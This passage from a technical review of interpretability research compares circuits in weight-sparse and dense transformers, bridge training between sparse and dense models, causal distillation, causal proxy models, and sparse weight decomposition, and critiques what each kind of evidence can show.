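Sheng and Fu compared circuits across sparsity levels more systematically. Their transformer predicts proof steps called *tactics*, which are commands in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They trained it with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 90 per cent of its weights fixed at zero, from three random starting points at each level. After reinforcement learning, average accuracy was above 93 per cent at every level, so the models behaved similarly.

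Whether their circuits were similar depended on the measure. Sheng and Fu first listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit and measured the overlap as Wu and colleagues did, with 1 meaning identical lists. Between the dense model and the 75 per cent sparse one, the overlap was 0.666 when the program broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, but 0.028 when it broke them at random. The higher figure is not strong evidence of a shared mechanism, because many heads had tied scores and numerical order tended to pick the same low-numbered heads in both models.

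The low figure doesn't show that the mechanisms differ, either. If two heads in the same layer trade places, along with all their weights, the network computes exactly what it did before. The numbering is therefore arbitrary, and the work of head 7 in one network may fall to head 90 in another. (Draye and colleagues have less of a problem here, because their sparse model inherits its heads from the original.)

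A better measure does not depend on the numbering. Sheng and Fu grouped connections by layer, by the kinds of component they join, and by whether those components are also used in simpler proofs, then compared the ten strongest groups.

| Circuits compared | Overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Dense and 25% sparse | 0.287 | 0.215 |
| Dense and 50% sparse | 0.326 | 0.186 |
| Dense and 75% sparse | 0.163 | 0.155 |
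| Dense and 90% sparse | 0.167 | 0.109 |
| Two dense models with different starting points | 0.363 | Not given |

An overlap of 0.163 means that about three groups in ten are the same, hardly more than chance would produce. Two dense models share about five in ten. By this measure, the 75 per cent sparse model resembles a dense model less than two dense models resemble each other, while the 50 per cent sparse model resembles a dense model nearly as much as another dense model does. Each comparison between dense and sparse uses only one pair of networks, so the drop between 50 and 75 per cent may be due to chance. Gao and colleagues' sparsest models are far sparser than any in this experiment.

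In a proof that Sheng and Fu chose as typical, both models followed roughly the same steps. Early components read the relevant tokens, middle ones selected what to use, and a late attention layer wrote the result. The specific components differed, and MLPs made up a larger share of the sparse circuit. This fits the weak form of universality, though steps this general might appear in almost any transformer that solves the task.

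Even within one network, the overlap between circuits is an unreliable guide to whether they use the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits from the same models under five input conditions. Of the connections found in only one condition, at least 87 per cent appeared in just one of three repeated extractions, so most of the apparent differences between circuits were noise. The connections common to all five conditions built up the answer through the layers in nearly the same way as the full circuit.

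*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that for some pairs of variants of a single task, neither variant's circuit worked on the other variant. The median overlap between circuits in these pairs was 0.45, compared with 0.54 in pairs where each circuit worked on both variants. This gap is too small to reliably tell from overlap alone whether two circuits are interchangeable.

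### Agreement on familiar data

Comparing two networks' behavior avoids having to match their parts, but the choice of inputs matters. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second attention layer of their trained bracket networks, as researchers often do to make a network easier to understand, by reducing its 32-dimensional queries and keys to their few most important directions. They then checked whether the simplified network still made the same predictions.

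With only four directions, the simplified network agreed almost perfectly with the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original still closed nearly all the brackets correctly, but the simplified network often gave a different answer. The main directions encoded coarse facts, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even. These were usually enough for familiar patterns, but new ones required finer distinctions, which lay in the directions the researchers had discarded.

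Another simplification would instead have led someone relying on it to overestimate the original network. Friedman and colleagues restricted the attention head to its highest-scoring token, rather than letting it spread its attention across tokens. The simplified network matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on lists nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was right about 75 per cent of the time.

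They found similar gaps in a four-layer model trained on Java functions. The simplified versions matched the original model less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, though not on more deeply nested Java. The gap was largest for closing brackets and repeating earlier names. Simplifying one copying head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75 per cent in Java and as low as 61 per cent in the other languages. Closing brackets and repeating names are the kind of precise, rule-like tasks that researchers favour when studying circuits, including in weight-sparse models.

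A simplified network can behave differently from the original on new data even though it keeps nearly all of the original's weights. A sparse network trained separately shares no weights with a dense one, so their agreement on ordinary text is even weaker evidence that they use the same mechanism.

The same problem can arise earlier, between a sparse network and the circuit extracted from it, as Drori found with the pronoun circuits in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. A researcher can use an extracted circuit to draw conclusions about a dense network only if the circuit matches the sparse network and the sparse network matches the dense one, both on inputs not used to find the circuit. Gao and colleagues' test on long lists met both conditions for one predicted error, but their stray-bracket attack has so far met only the first.

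## Can an interpretable network be coupled to an ordinary one so that its explanation carries over?

A designer can train an interpretable network to share an ordinary network's internal states, or to respond to interventions as the ordinary network does. What researchers learn from the interpretable network should then apply to the ordinary one, to the extent that the training succeeds. In sparse attention post-training, by contrast, Draye and colleagues start from an ordinary model but let its circuits change.

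### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

In the last experiment of their work on weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues tried training a weight-sparse model coupled to an already trained dense one. A *bridge* connects the two residual streams just before every attention block and every MLP. Its encoder multiplies the dense model's state by a matrix and keeps only the entries with the largest absolute values, which gives a state for the sparse model. Its decoder maps the sparse model's state to a state for the dense model using only a matrix.

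Training adds three terms to the usual next-token loss:

1. *Translation error.* On the same text, the encoder's output should match the sparse model's state, and the decoder's output should match the dense model's state.
2. *Dense-to-sparse runs.* The dense model processes the text up to some point, the encoder translates its state, and the sparse model finishes the run. The prediction should match the one that the dense model makes alone.
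3. *Sparse-to-dense runs.* The sparse model starts and the dense model finishes, with the same target.

With f_i and g_i for the encoder and decoder at point i, the first term is

Σ over i of [ error( f_i(h_dense,i), h_sparse,i ) + error( g_i(h_sparse,i), h_dense,i ) ],

where "error" is a normalised squared difference. The hybrid runs are there because a small translation error can still fall on exactly the numbers that later layers depend on. A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are 256 ways to take each block from one model or the other. Gao and colleagues would ideally train on all such combinations, but they use only runs that switch models once, of which there are 14.

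To carry an explanation across, they prune the sparse model to find a circuit for a task and pick one channel that seems to hold something meaningful. They then compute an edit for the dense model:

change in dense state = s × (value wanted − present value) × (the decoder's weights for that channel).

The strength s runs from 0 to 1, and the value wanted comes from another prompt. Suppose the channel is 2 after a double quotation mark and −2 after a single one, and the decoder's weights for it are 0.3 and −0.1. At full strength, the edit adds −4 × 0.3 = −1.2 to one number in the dense model's state and −4 × −0.1 = 0.4 to another. (A further factor corrects for the different sizes of the two models' states.)

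Gao and colleagues report two such edits. In the first, the prompt contained a double-quoted string, and they moved the sparse model's quote-type channel towards its value for a single-quoted string. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In the second, the model had to write a colon after "while True" but start a new line after "return True". One channel in the sparse model is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except", all of which should end in a colon. When the prompt was "return True", they moved this channel towards its value for "while True". This made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first edit, and they describe the second edit as partial.

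Bridge training never changes just one channel, so it is encouraging that both edits worked. But two hand-picked channels, from different sparse models coupled to the same four-layer dense model, are very little evidence. A researcher could perhaps have got the first result without any sparse model, by subtracting the dense model's average state on double-quoted strings from its average on single-quoted ones and adding the difference. The first edit shows that the dense model stores the type of quotation mark roughly along that direction, but not that a later head retrieves it with the two-step algorithm found in the sparse model.

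When Gao and colleagues announced the work in November 2025, they called the results on existing models "preliminary" and said their main hope was a fully interpretable model of moderate size. The conference abstract still uses that word. Drori's public code can also train bridges, and somebody has since used the procedure to couple a two-layer sparse model, with one weight in 64 nonzero, to Drori's small dense model of simple stories. The release, *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625*, contains the weights after three billion tokens of training but no test of whether an explanation carries over.

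An obvious obstacle is that the sparse model needs far more compute than a dense model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues suggest coupling a sparse model to a frontier model only on a narrow range of text, such as cases of deception or refusal. Nobody seems to have tried this yet.

### Another network in place of the causal model

Interchange intervention training needs a causal model only to supply the right output after a swap, and a second network can supply that too. Let T be a finished *teacher* network, S a *student*, N a group of the student's units, and Π(N) the group in the teacher aligned with it. The loss becomes

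Σ over b, s of ℓ( swap(T, b, s, Π(N)), swap(S, b, s, N) ).

The designer no longer has to know an algorithm for the task, which was the main restriction on the original method. But the aligned units no longer have names, and if the student is as hard to interpret as the teacher, even perfect agreement between them doesn't explain how either network works.

In *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (2021), Wu, Geiger and colleagues used this loss to compress a model rather than explain one. Distillation trains a small student model to imitate a large teacher, usually by matching its outputs and some of its internal states. Their teacher was the 12-layer BERT, and their students had three or six layers. Each training step replaced the states of 30 per cent of the tokens in one aligned layer of the student with states from another sentence, and did the same in the teacher. In their illustration,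 the base is "I ate some" followed by a blank, and the source is a sentence about water. After the swap, the teacher fills the blank with "pizza" and the student with "salad", so training adjusts the student's weights to make "pizza" more likely.

| Six-layer student | Standard distillation | With swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) | 15.69 | 13.59 |
| Language understanding (GLUE average) | 75.80 | 76.67 |
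| Named entities (F1) | 92.12 | 92.35 |
| Question answering (exact match) | 70.23 | 71.96 |

The figures are averages over 15 runs, and the baseline used the same data. The three-layer student improved as well, with perplexity falling from 29.51 to 24.85. (Its reported gain of more than 30 points in exact answers is probably a misprint, because the baseline's figure repeats a perplexity from the next row of the table.)

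All of these are task scores. Wu and colleagues did not report how often student and teacher agree after swaps on new sentences, the result that would matter for an explanation. The swaps also give the student extra training signals from states that no sentence produces, and that alone might account for the gains. *MCD* (2026), a recent follow-up for models that take both images and text, trains the student to change its prediction as the teacher does when the relevant evidence is removed from the prompt. This constrains how the student responds to inputs but not its internal states.

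### Proxies that predict the effect of a concept

A *causal proxy model* is meant to explain another model's predictions. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) took classifiers that give restaurant reviews one to five stars and asked how a rating would change if, for example, the reviewer had disliked the food. They could test this with the CEBaB benchmark, which starts from 2,299 real reviews. People rewrote these to change the opinion of the food, service, noise or ambiance while keeping the rest, for a total of 15,089 texts.

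The proxy P begins as a copy of the classifier C and learns two things. On an ordinary review, it should give the same output as C. For a changed concept, it minimises

ℓ( C(rewritten review), swap(P, original review, source, H) ),

where H is a block of units reserved for that concept and the source is any third review with the desired opinion. The proxy never sees the rewritten review, so information about the change can reach its output only through H. At test time, a researcher can then ask about the food by swapping one block.

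The score is the distance between the predicted and actual changes in the classifier's output on rewritten reviews held out from training, so lower is better. In these results, the proxies were trained on human rewrites.

| Classifier | Best earlier method | GPT-3 rewrites the review | Proxy explains classifier | Proxy explains itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent design | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

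The proxies clearly beat the earlier methods, which had not been trained on rewritten reviews. Even training one of the best earlier methods on such reviews hardly improved it. Having GPT-3 write the changed review and running the classifier on it did about as well as the proxy.

Wu and colleagues also trained a proxy without internal swaps, by adding a special token to the review that means, for example, "food: negative". For a BERT classifier, both kinds of proxy had an error of 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method. So a proxy can predict the classifier's reactions well whether or not it keeps each concept in its own block. The training also never intervenes inside the classifier, which only receives different text. The proxy therefore gives a good account of what the classifier responds to, but doesn't show where or how the classifier represents food.

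Researchers can still learn something about the proxy itself from the block of units. In one example, "loud" was the main word that acted through the noise block, though "delicious" wrongly appeared under service. Since the proxies rated reviews about as accurately as the original classifiers, Wu and colleagues suggest using the proxy instead, so the explanation would not need to carry over.

### An explainer that writes sentences

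*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, December 2025) applies the idea to classifiers that combine images and text, to explain them in plain English. The classifier consists of an encoder, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and a *head*, which turns the list into a class. The classifier stays fixed. GPT-2 small receives the encoder's list and writes an explanation. Another module condenses GPT-2's output scores into a new list, which a copy of the head classifies.

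Four losses train the explainer. The first trains GPT-2 to write text like the reference explanations, which people wrote for two of the datasets and GPT-4o drafted for the third. The second trains the copied head to give the same class as the original, and the third keeps its weights close to the original's. The fourth penalises differences between the two heads' outputs when the training program swaps a random 20 per cent of the neurons in both.

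Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that the explainer is a causal abstraction of the classifier if the two heads are identical and the part between them, including GPT-2, returns exactly the list it received. Low loss does not ensure the second condition, because a head with three classes gives the same answer for many different lists. Even meeting that condition would only mean that the information is preserved through GPT-2's output scores. The reason given after "because" in a sentence could still be unrelated to the classifier.

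Their test does use interventions that were not used in training. For each test input, they search for a small change to the encoder's list that changes the classifier's predicted class, feed the changed list to the explainer, and check whether the explainer's prediction changes too. The score combines this agreement with the share of cases in which the explainer outputs a class at all. The table gives the score without and with the last two losses (similar weights and matching swaps).

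| Classifier | Hateful memes | Does the image support the sentence? | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP+MFB | 10.5 → 52.7 | 41.3 → 76.2 | 58.8 → 60.4 |
| VisualBERT | 40.7 → 51.5 | 68.9 → 63.8 | 9.9 → 40.2 |
| FLAVA | 45.2 → 25.1 | 67.6 → 68.5 | 29.0 → 44.9 |
| Qwen-VL | 65.6 → 66.0 | 69.6 → 80.8 | 8.3 → 28.7 |

The average gain is about 12 points, though the results come from a single random seed and two of the twelve scores fell. The two losses were also introduced at the same time, so the gain may not come from the swaps. Fine-tuning a larger vision-language model to imitate the classifier gave much lower agreement on two of the datasets. On questions about images, however, the fine-tuned model reached an F1 of 94 on ordinary inputs, compared with 61 to 88 for the explainer across the four classifiers.

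All these scores evaluate only the class, not the stated reason. When one classifier answered yes to whether a picture showed a storm, the explainer generated "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier relies on a shortcut. That may be true, but they could have checked by giving the classifier a colour version of the picture.

### Rewriting the weights instead

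*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, from August 2026, avoids a second network. Yan and colleagues replace a weight matrix W in a finished model with a product of two matrices that consist largely of zeros,

W ≈ AB.

A row of new *bottleneck units* lies between A and B. Each unit adds up a few inputs, according to its column of A, and passes the sum to a few outputs, according to its row of B. This can greatly reduce the number of connections. If each of 100 inputs feeds each of 100 outputs with a weight of 1, the matrix has 10,000 connections, but one unit that sums the inputs and passes on the total needs only 200.

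Real matrices are not so tidy, so the product is an approximation. The method looks for A and B that minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

over states h that the model enters on real text, with a fixed number of nonzero weights. Researchers can then rank and disable the bottleneck units as they would neurons.

Yan and colleagues first replaced one MLP matrix at a time in GPT-2 small, in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and in Qwen3.5-27B. They compared the method with *transcoders*, which are trained substitutes for an MLP with few active units, and with a method that learns components of the weights. The released code accepts a comparison only if the substitutes' losses differ by at most 0.001. At equal loss, the sparse factors gave circuits with fewer connections on tasks such as choosing the right pronoun. Fitting the sparse factors also took less than 1 per cent of the text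 that the trained substitutes needed.

With half the entries in the factors at zero, the loss of the released checkpoints rose by only 0.0009 for GPT-2 and fell by 0.0004 for Qwen3.5-27B. Fitting the Qwen factors took only 2,048 tokens of text. Qwen3.5-27B is by far the largest model in any of these experiments, but the test is easy because the rest of the model is intact, and changing one matrix in a middle layer may have little effect on a large model.

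Replacing all 48 matrices in GPT-2's layers is a harder test, because the errors accumulate.

| Version of GPT-2 small | Text used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors | 4.2 million tokens | 3.90 |
| Sparse factors, then fine-tuned | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |
| Weight-sparse model trained from scratch | 2.9 billion tokens | 3.45 |

All three models have 26.77 million nonzero weights in their layers. The fine-tuned model performs as well as the one trained from scratch and needed less than 1 per cent as much text. On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were about the same size. On the other two, disabling the fine-tuned model's circuits hurt its performance, as the test requires, but disabling the scratch-trained model's circuits did little or no damage. The fine-tuned model's loss is still about 0.15 higher than the original GPT-2's, which corresponds to about 14 per cent less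 probability on the correct token.

The drop from 3.90 to 3.44 raises the question of whether the circuits explain the original GPT-2 or only the fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning keeps the pattern of connections but changes their strengths to improve predictions, not to match the original weights, so the resulting network could compute some things differently. Yan and colleagues also score each circuit against the network with the replaced matrices, so even a perfect score would not show how well the circuit matches the original GPT-2.

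Even the factors for one matrix match the original mainly on typical text. With three quarters of the entries at zero, the product of the factors differed from GPT-2's matrix by about 41 per cent of the matrix's size, but the loss rose by only 0.008. The errors lie mostly in directions that ordinary text seldom uses. An intervention can easily push the network in one of those directions, where the original and the substitute may behave differently.

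In one experiment, Yan and colleagues edited a weight matrix in the original GPT-2, using the inputs of one bottleneck unit to decide when the edit should take effect. On the prompt "The opposite of up is", the edit raised the score of "down" relative to "left" by 0.216, and it barely affected seven unrelated prompts. It had smaller side effects than edits based on a random unit or on a standard fine-tuning method. An edit built directly from GPT-2's state on that prompt did even better, so the unit was useful here but not necessary.

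### What a coupling has to show

Two networks can give the same output on every input, have the same internal states and pass every hybrid run, yet compute their answers differently. Suppose an ordinary network stores a number twice, so that h1 and h2 are always equal, and computes its answer from h1. A structured network has the same two units but uses h2. A bridge that copies both values has no translation error, and either network can take over from the other halfway without changing the answer. But setting h1 to zero changes only the ordinary network's answer, so someone who studied the structured network would wrongly conclude that the ordinary one uses h2.

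A coupling has to pass tests on interventions, including kinds that training did not use. Otherwise the structured network may have learned the right responses to the training swaps without matching the ordinary network's computation. If training swapped one part at a time, researchers should try swapping several at once, as well as ablations and edits of different sizes. They should also edit random channels by the same amount, since a large enough edit in almost any direction may change an answer.

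The tests have to run in both directions. Transferring the quote-mark edit from the sparse model to the dense one showed that the dense model responds to the feature. To test whether the dense model depends on the feature, a researcher would remove it from the dense model and compare the damage with what the sparse model predicts. Backup components could make the actual damage very different from the prediction.

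The explanation could also be incomplete, because the translation may leave out something that affects the output. A dense state h splits into the part that survives translation to the sparse model and back, g(f(h)), and a remainder. If the explanation is complete, replacing the remainder with the one from another input should leave the output unchanged. This applies the strictness test from interchange intervention training to a bridge. The translation should also be simple because, as Sutter and colleagues pointed out, a flexible enough map can match almost any two systems. Bridges are fairly simple, since they use single matrices and a rule for dropping small values.

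Errors in explaining the structured network and errors in the coupling can add up. If an explanation correctly predicts the structured network's response to 90 per cent of interventions, and that network agrees with the ordinary one on 90 per cent, the explanation is guaranteed to be right about the ordinary network on only 80 per cent. A better test would be to write down what the explanation predicts for the ordinary network, intervene on that network directly, and count how often the predictions are right. Gao and colleagues' two edits are a first step towards such a test, and the proxies for restaurant reviews passed a larger version that used changes to the input.
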